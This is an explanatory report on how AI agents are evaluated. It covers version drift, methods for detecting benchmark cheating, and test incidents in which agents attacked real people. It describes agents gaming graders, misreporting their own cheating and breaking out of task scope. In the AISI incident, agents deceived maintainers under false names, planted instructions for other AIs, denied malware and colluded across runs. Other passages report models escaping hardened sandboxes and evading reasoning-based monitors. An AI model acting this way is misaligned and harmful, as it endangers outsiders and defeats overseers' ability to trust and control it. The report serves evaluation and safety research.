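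If a model can do something, its successors usually can too, but not always. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. It gave this figure in a footnote and had not yet published the analysis behind it, so it is unclear how many of the declines are larger than chance would produce. Models can still improve steadily overall despite such declines. For example, a new model that improves on 40 of 100 tasks and gets worse on 20 will probably have a higher average score, but it will be worse for a company that depends on one of those 20 tasks.

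Evidence on whether newer models are safer is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both increases were larger than statistical uncertainty could explain. The rate for Z.ai's GLM fell from 30.4 to 25.0 percent.

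*V³AST-Bench* found mostly improvements in coding agents. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 on 719 combinations of task and harness, with up to four runs in each. In 227 combinations the older model caused harm at least once and the newer one never did, while the reverse happened in only seven. GPT-5.6 Sol improved less over GPT-5.5. In the combinations where both caused harm at least once, the share of harmful runs fell only from 93.6 to 89.0 percent. The two benchmarks test different models and different kinds of failure, so both results can be right. Together, the results are a reason to rerun safety tests on each new version.

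Academic papers are especially likely to reach readers after their results have gone out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared the best model each paper tested with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers it could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

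The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 percent of the papers with readable full text stated when testing took place. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scorable model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller because teams that record dates also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers were too late. The gap exists either way, but 10.45 points may overstate it.

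About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Reasoning models can work through a problem before answering, but only 21.2 percent of the full texts on these models disclosed whether this feature was on. An old model's failures without it can therefore be presented as evidence of what "AI" cannot do. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments with newer models, so the audit does not show that any particular paper's conclusion is wrong.

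Publication time adds to the lag. In a smaller audit of 40 publications, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. Such a study can remain a good record of what that model did, but it becomes misleading if it draws conclusions about what AI can do now.

### What would make results easier to repeat?

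The easiest precaution is to request a pinned version (a snapshot with a fixed name) instead of an alias, so that the provider's next release doesn't replace the model mid-study. But the provider can still change the filters or serving software around a pinned model, and the snapshot is available only until the provider retires it.

A stronger form of pinning uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, the code almost certainly changes too. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available, so an evaluator can later confirm that a deployment is identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that providers could pin deployments much more firmly than most do. A hash of the weights alone would not be enough, because other parts of the system can change. *The name is not the model* reports a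 case where a single alias led to different systems, and the component that determined whether the answer was safe was outside the weights. The test covered only one alias with 100 requests, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

Access to retired models would help most when the models are closed. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders cannot use the stored weights. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a retired model, but probably few academic groups could afford it. Occasional access to retired models for a small set of tests would be more useful to evaluators, since most comparisons need only a few days of runs.

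An evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it again without the developer's permission. This is the most dependable way to repeat a result about the model itself, provided the evaluator also saves the software and settings. A saved copy is much less useful for checking claims about products, because each host can add its own filters and quantization. Evaluators cannot use this method for the many leading models whose developers do not release the weights.

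Evaluators can at least keep a record of how a hosted model changes. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that papers include a small set of test requests, a machine-readable description of the system and a script that repeats the requests later. If a result stops reproducing, the script can help show whether the service has changed. The test requests should include some that safeguards ought to block, since harmless ones may not reveal a new filter.

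Developers could help more by disclosing changes as they make them. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large shift in capability or refusals should trigger a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour should trigger an update to the documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt should go into a public log. They leave the exact thresholds open. Developers might also tune their models to stay within the thresholds on known test prompts, so some prompts would have to remain secret.

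For an evaluation to be repeatable, its report has to give the exact snapshot name, the host, the run dates and the settings, including the reasoning mode and token budget. It should specify which safeguards were on and whether another model answered any of the requests. The harness, tasks and grader need version numbers too. If the figures come from several snapshots, as with Opus 4.7, the report should state which snapshot produced each figure.

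Evaluators should also keep the result of every run and, where safety and confidentiality allow, the transcripts. Once a model snapshot is no longer available, other people can still use these records to correct grading mistakes or find runs that ended because the token budget ran out, but they can't find out what the model would have done with a larger budget.

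## Did the agent solve the task or exploit the test?

A score records only which runs the grader passed. Transcripts can show that an agent passed some runs by finding the answer online or fooling the scoring program instead of solving the task. They can also show that other runs failed for reasons that had little to do with ability, such as a refusal, a broken tool or a task with no solution.

Correcting only one of these errors can make a result less accurate. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 50 of 100 tasks. A missing program makes it fail 8 of those, and it passes 8 of the other 50 by cheating. The errors cancel, so its score of 50 is correct. An evaluator who installs the program but doesn't check for cheating will report 58, and one who disqualifies the cheating but doesn't notice the missing program will report 42.

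### Passing without doing the task

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the center's old transcripts for unearned passes and found two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, perhaps from a web page or a file left in the sandbox by mistake. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might disable a failing check instead of fixing the fault that caused the failure.

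Contamination can also happen during training, if a model learns a benchmark's questions or answers. Using only tasks written after the model's release prevents this, but CAISI points out that an agent with internet access may still look up the answer during the test.

Unearned passes were rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. They made up at least 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, and a similar share on SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 4.8 percent on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must attack a server through a particular known flaw. Several models found ways around the flaw in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would probably remove much of the problem. Failed attempts to exploit the test were much more common. All 14 models CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded.

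Other evaluators have found larger effects. CAISI's *Background* reports that when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 percent. Such a drop matters most when comparing models, because a model that looks up the answers gains an advantage over one that uses the intended method.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

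| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Suppose an agent attempts one task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly once and passes three times by cheating. Its success rate is 33 percent if the cheating runs count as failures, 83 percent if they count as successes and 67 percent if the evaluator discards them.

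Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent completes a task within the rules, which is what a customer who would reject the shortcut needs to know. But this measure may underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have completed the task without it.

If evaluators count cheating as success, the score measures how often the agent passes by any means. This could be useful to someone who wants to know how easily the agent can defeat a scoring system, but it is poor evidence of skill at the tasks.

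Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated measures how well it does when it follows the rules. An agent probably cheats more often on tasks it cannot solve, so discarding those runs would remove mostly failures and make the estimated time horizon too long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

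The horizons differ so much partly because the fitted curve turns modest differences in success rates into large differences in time. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of about 57, 87 and 95 percent on an 8-hour task. The scarcity of long tasks makes this worse. The essay *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticized METR's original task set for having only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 were making their progress.

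METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave the 11.3-hour estimate, but it did not endorse this or either of the other two estimates as a robust measurement. The estimates differed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how cheating was counted. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating its reviewers missed would count as success.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than a sound measurement would have been. Cheating could have affected those benchmark results too, and a particular model could be well above the trend.

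The same problem had appeared on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4, which METR added to its published list in April 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the scoring rule determined which model appeared to be ahead.

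### How often five models tried to cheat

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI used a language model to search transcripts of capture-the-flag tasks for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. The rate was 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could easily explain the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

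These rates do not mean that up to 14 percent of AISI's results were false, because many attempts fail and AISI has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result. To its knowledge, no published result includes a success from undetected cheating.

AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. They are lower bounds only if the monitor raised few false alarms, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

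AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suggests that how developers train a model matters more. The evidence is thin, since it covers only five models from two developers. An earlier study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found more cheating in more capable models, using benchmark tasks that the researchers had made impossible to solve honestly. Counting passes on such tasks measures skill at finding a shortcut as well as willingness to use one. AISI also counted failed attempts, which may explain some of the difference.

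### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Asking the models what they had done did not reliably reveal cheating. The models AISI tested did not consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model described its action accurately but said the rules allowed it. The model may have misunderstood the task, so a false answer is not necessarily an attempt to deceive.

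Reasoning traces were not enough to detect cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes before each action, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87 percent of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases. AISI could not do this analysis for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

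A trace is still useful when it mentions the shortcut. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which is good evidence that the model had at least recognised the problem. A trace without such a passage is much weaker evidence that the model did not cheat, so evaluators need to check the agent's actions, including the commands it ran and the files it opened.

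### When the score is too low

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that evaluators can learn from a pass rate how often an agent failed, but not why. To find out, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Developers released these models between February 2024 and May 2025, so the rates are out of date, but evaluators can run into the same problems with newer models.

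One model did not engage with the task in at least 30 percent of its runs. Those transcripts were about 800 messages long, and 95 percent of the model's messages were refusals. It usually submitted these refusals through the tool meant for flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 runs. The grader marked these runs as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted.

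Other models gave up more gradually. In a sample of ten tasks that no model had solved, 20 to 60 percent of the messages from three of the models claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. Better prompts or a different harness might have raised these scores. (Sandbagging could also lower a score.)

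Rerunning refused tasks with a prompt or a version of the model that avoids the refusals is better than leaving them out of the calculation. If a model passes 35 of 100 runs and refuses in 30, leaving out the refusals raises its pass rate from 35% to 50%. This has the same weakness as discarding runs with cheating, because the model may have refused the tasks it was least able to solve.

Tasks with no solution also lower scores, and they favour agents that cheat. If 5 tasks out of 100 are impossible, the highest honest score is 95, so an agent that scores 97 must have cheated at least twice. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

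### How evaluators review transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding what question a review should answer, then collecting the transcripts along with the scores, settings and details of each task. The team included staff from AISI, CAISI and METR. In the paper's worked example, models had done unexpectedly badly on capture-the-flag tasks, and the researchers wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended.

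Reviewers should next read some transcripts. A random sample gives a general picture but often misses rare problems. If 0.3 percent of runs contain an unearned pass, as on Cybench, a random sample of 50 will contain none about 86 percent of the time. Reviewers should also choose runs that look suspicious. Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that passed in very few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut, and runs that ended at the token limit or produced tool errors. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones also deserves a closer look.

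Once reviewers know what to look for, they can use software to search all the transcripts. A simple text search can find a standard error message, but it was not enough to find refusals in the worked example because models phrased them in many ways. The researchers instead had a language model read each transcript and classify it as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. A partial refusal meant the agent objected but still made real progress, and an indirect refusal meant it avoided the task without saying no.

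Finding cheating is harder because the reviewer has to know how the agent was supposed to solve the task. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving three language models the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the messages that contain the evidence. For its published results, CAISI used cases where the average confidence was at least 5.

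CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, including any internet search, and then narrowed the criteria. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that this reduced the risk of missing a type of cheating altogether. People can dismiss a false alarm when they read the transcript, but they will probably never read a run that the reviewers didn't flag.

People then check the automated reviewer's work. They need to read both flagged and unflagged transcripts, ideally before seeing the reviewer's verdicts. If the judgment is subjective, several people should make it independently. In the worked example, the automated reviewer and a researcher assigned the same category, out of four, in 99 percent of 400 cases. The researchers then refined one definition and tested the new version on the same validation set, so a fresh set would have been a stricter test.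 Such high agreement would also be harder to achieve for cheating, which is usually less obvious than a refusal.

After the human check, evaluators correct the scores. CAISI suggests that people can find and discard the affected runs if cheating is rare. If it is common, evaluators can add a second grader that automatically marks those runs as failures. Discarding runs and failing them can give very different results, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, so evaluators should choose the rule before they see the scores.

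A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, which shows whether the agent can do the task without it. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in its cyber tests it lets agents install software and visit approved websites, because real attackers use the internet and a complete ban could make the agents look weaker than they are. After repairing a task, evaluators may have to rerun older models on it, as METR did for Time Horizon 1.1.

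All this takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may make it hard for outside evaluators to do the checking that a high-confidence result requires.

### Was it cheating or a misunderstanding?

Some "cheating" may be a reasonable response to unclear instructions. CAISI found several faults in its own instructions. It had not told agents on Cybench that they could not look up flags or published solutions. On CVE-Bench, it had made the opposite mistake by forbidding agents to look up any more information about the vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. That rule put obedient agents at a disadvantage by denying them a legitimate method that less obedient agents could use.

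The objection makes little difference to a capability claim. An agent that copies a flag from a published solution has not demonstrated that it can break into the system, even if nobody told it not to search. CAISI therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure and doesn't try to judge what the model understood. AISI's definition depends more on the scope and rules of the task, so the two institutes' cheating rates are not directly comparable.

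What counts as cheating also depends on the claim being tested. On CVE-Bench, some agents knocked a server offline by overloading it instead of exploiting the flaw as intended. Those runs are not evidence that the agents could exploit the flaw, but an attacker who only wanted the server offline would have succeeded.

The objection is much stronger against a claim about inclination. In AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, adding one sentence about scope greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's misconduct, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI attributes Sol's misbehaviour partly to reading instructions too permissively and partly to overeagerness to finish the task. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive, though an agent that oversteps its instructions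 may do its user the same damage with or without one.

Misunderstanding the rules is a poor explanation when a model recognised that an action might be cheating and took it anyway. Evaluators can estimate how much of the other cheating came from misunderstanding by clarifying the rules and repeating the tasks. If the cheating nearly stops, unclear instructions probably caused most of it. The new rules should be general, because an agent could learn about a particular shortcut from a rule that describes it.

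### What to report about disqualified runs

METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is useful even though METR endorses no single figure, because readers can see how much the result depends on the scoring rule. Other reports should also give the score under each reasonable rule when the choice of rule substantially changes the result.

Evaluators should also state how many runs the reviewers flagged, how many they confirmed as cheating and which tasks those runs came from. Disqualifying 30 of 600 runs may barely change a time horizon if the runs are spread across short tasks, but may change it greatly if they are all on the longest ones. Evaluators should also report the number of refusals, tool failures and broken tasks, and how they handled them. Readers need to know how the evaluator searched for cheating, how much the search probably missed, what the instructions prohibited and whether the agent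 had internet access.

The transcripts themselves are even more useful. CAISI learned from posted transcripts that other evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI was allowing it. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which was correct. When users discovered that agents could find later versions of the code in the project's stored history, they could use the public transcripts to work out how much this had affected the leaderboard.

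### The trade-off with private tasks

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident, and for agents to find the answers online. But the evaluator has to send the tasks to whoever runs the model. So when METR tests an open-weight model through an outside host, it requires a host that will not retain the data.

Keeping tasks private does not prevent grader gaming. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks and is not public, yet it had the highest rate of unearned passes in CAISI's results. An agent can find a fault in the scoring program during the run even if it has never seen the task.

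Private tasks are also harder to check, because outsiders cannot look for broken tasks, test the grader or decide for themselves whether a disqualified solution was legitimate. AISI's assurance that it knows of no undetected cheating in its published results therefore depends largely on its own review.

CAISI suggests that evaluators publish a representative subset of the tasks and transcripts and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then check the grading on the public part. If a later model does much better on the public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

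## How can dangerous abilities be tested without harming anyone outside the test?

Evaluators who test an agent's hacking skills also have to protect people outside the test. To find out what an attacker could do with a model, they want to give it working tools and internet access and remove its safeguards. Each of these changes makes the test more realistic but also makes an accident more serious. The tools work on any computer the agent can reach, internet access lets it reach strangers' computers, and without safeguards the product's own filters cannot stop an attack. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing under these conditions took action against real people.

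### Four days in July

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in total, inside virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was standard in its cyber tests.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's work and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

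Staff then searched all 122 runs, using automated scans and reading transcripts. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and apparently mistook an unrelated project for part of the exercise. It invented a reviewer who vouched for its malicious change, wrote to the project's maintainers under false names, and tried to plant instructions for other AI tools to follow. When someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change.

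One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI has identified no real-world harm, but an outsider who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. It notified GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted.

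### Why it happened

The agents used an internet connection that AISI had opened so that they could download tools; they did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had not expected them to use the connection against people. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Given that and the disabled classifiers, he was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets. These conditions explain why the attacks were possible, but not why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44.

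Faulty tasks also contributed. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But in some runs, an agent acted against outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The omission probably mattered, since adding one sentence about scope later prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation.

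AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, which allowed the attacks to continue but did not cause them. The first unsanctioned action dates from 25 July, three days before the alert from general security monitoring.

The remaining cause is the model's own conduct, since nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Differences between models suggest that this conduct mattered. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in AISI's 100 simulated supply-chain scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task, so the result may not mean that it was more careful.

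### Did Mythos 5 think its targets were real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out how much this apparent belief influenced its behaviour.

They started at the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious change, using the summary of earlier work that the harness had given it. They added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

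With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued circularly that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. The team identified 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models it tested, all in favour of the maintainer being simulated.

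Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

The experiments do not show that Mythos 5 knew during the incident that it was attacking a real person, because the direct question may have prompted the answer. When models continued the attack, they reasoned about harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. In many runs, then, the model may have formed no view on whether it was attacking a real person.

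The harness may also have helped preserve the mistake. The original summary described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim", so later stages of the run began with the error stated as fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones before their experiments, but Mythos 5 still attacked, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

### Anthropic's four incidents

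Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, involving seven runs. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the agents connected to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. The models ran without cyber safeguards, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

| Model | What happened | How it treated signs that the target was real |
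|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by one of the systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Explained them away or ignored them |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was in scope |
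| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Decided it was in a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

The public repository removed the malicious package within an hour, but it had already reached 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The package could have done much more damage if ordinary users had installed it.

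In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

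One of Anthropic's experiments seems to contradict AISI's. When the latest tool output included an explicit statement that a machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The position of the warning may explain part of the difference. In another experiment, a reminder about scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work and started its test when the agent was already about to attack. An instruction given at the start of a run may therefore offer little protection by the end if the run lasts a day or more.

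Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Meta's August notice about an incident during an outside company's cyber evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model. Meta traced the incident to a misconfiguration. They also cite a September NBC News report that a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

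In all these cases, a test gave a model a route to systems unrelated to the test. A check of the network settings could have revealed the fault in Anthropic's setup before the runs began, but AISI's connection was working as intended. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no cooperation between agents in its four incidents, while AISI found both. But Anthropic's models broke into real systems, while the most serious attempts by models in AISI's tests failed.

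### What evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its work at the start of October after making changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests, and finer controls limit what the agent can reach. Live monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

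The network controls are probably the most important of these changes, because they protect outsiders whatever the model tries to do. Monitoring is less dependable if it relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested its monitors on its incidents and found that the new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Live monitors should therefore check which systems an agent is actually contacting, regardless of how the agent describes them.

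Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task to its pre-release tests. The task has no solution within the permitted scope, so testers can see what a model does when it cannot succeed legitimately.

OpenAI has built offline environments for training and testing its frontier models, with several layers of isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then had its strongest models attack those layers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, so evaluators cannot assume that an environment is sealed just because it was designed to be.

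Like cyber tests, tests of how a model is inclined to behave need containment, even if nobody has asked the model to hack anything. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed the research group's website and impersonated staff during an outside company's alignment evaluation. The agents did not access any private data.

### What containment costs

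Cutting agents off from the internet completely can make them look weaker than they are, so CAISI lets them visit approved websites in its cyber tests. But evaluators have to guess in advance what an agent will need, and a skilled attacker might look for something that is not on the approved sites.

Containment is more likely to distort the results when the ability being tested involves other people. Evaluators need volunteers or simulated people to test whether an agent could talk a stranger into accepting malicious code. Volunteers know they are in a study and may be more suspicious than a busy programmer, while simulated people may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

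A simulated internet also has to be realistic enough that the model doesn't identify it as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because its reasoning so often raised the possibility of a simulation. In 89 percent of its runs on their 100 scenarios, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

Evaluators could tell the agent which parts of its environment are simulated, but that information has to be correct. Anthropic's prompts described a simulation without internet access, which the misconfiguration made untrue. Models can also wrongly assume they are in a simulation without being told so. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal use at the company. They therefore recommend treating an attack in a test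 as important evidence of misalignment even if the model said that its target was simulated.

For most capability tests, tighter containment seems worth the loss of realism. Evaluators can report the score as a lower bound and list the tools and websites the agent could use. Open access might give a more accurate score, but it puts people who never agreed to the test at risk.

### Why the counts are not rates for ordinary use

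AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, but that figure depends on which models it tested. The rate was 21 percent for Mythos 5 and about 1 percent for the other six models together. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Dividing Anthropic's incidents by the number of transcripts it searched would be even more misleading. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found the six runs involved in its first three incidents. That is one run in about 23,500, roughly 5,000 times lower than Mythos 5's rate in AISI's exercise. But in many of those transcripts, the agent may have had no working connection or no reason to look beyond its task. The scan also missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then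 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity, but these included many kinds of work that gave a model little reason to attack anyone.

To estimate the risk in ordinary use, researchers would need to count how often agents with normal safeguards have both a reason and an opportunity to attack an outsider, and how often they then do so. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has measured this. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but said it could not yet estimate how likely it was there.

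## What does observing agents in real use add to testing before release?

Planned tests cannot show how often released agents attack outsiders in ordinary use, or how often they make more common mistakes, such as paying the wrong refund. That evidence has to come from production, meaning the live service and the records it leaves.

### What a test leaves out

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds. In a test, an evaluator writes the customers' messages, fills the order database with invented records and resets everything after each run. Real customers contradict themselves, attach the wrong receipt and return a week later to a conversation the agent has only partly stored. Evaluators can copy a product's memory and past sessions into the test, as Singapore AISI advises, but they can include only the kinds of history they have thought of.

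The agent's surroundings also change. The shop may switch to another payment service, or a supplier may start using its own agent to answer the shop agent's messages. Mistakes last too, so if the agent records a return that never happened, the stock figures will be wrong for everyone who later relies on them, including the agent.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can get some of this realism without exposing anyone to the new model by taking conversations that users had with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A grader model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and the team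 compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

The team could compare replay with an older OpenAI test in 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. The older test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

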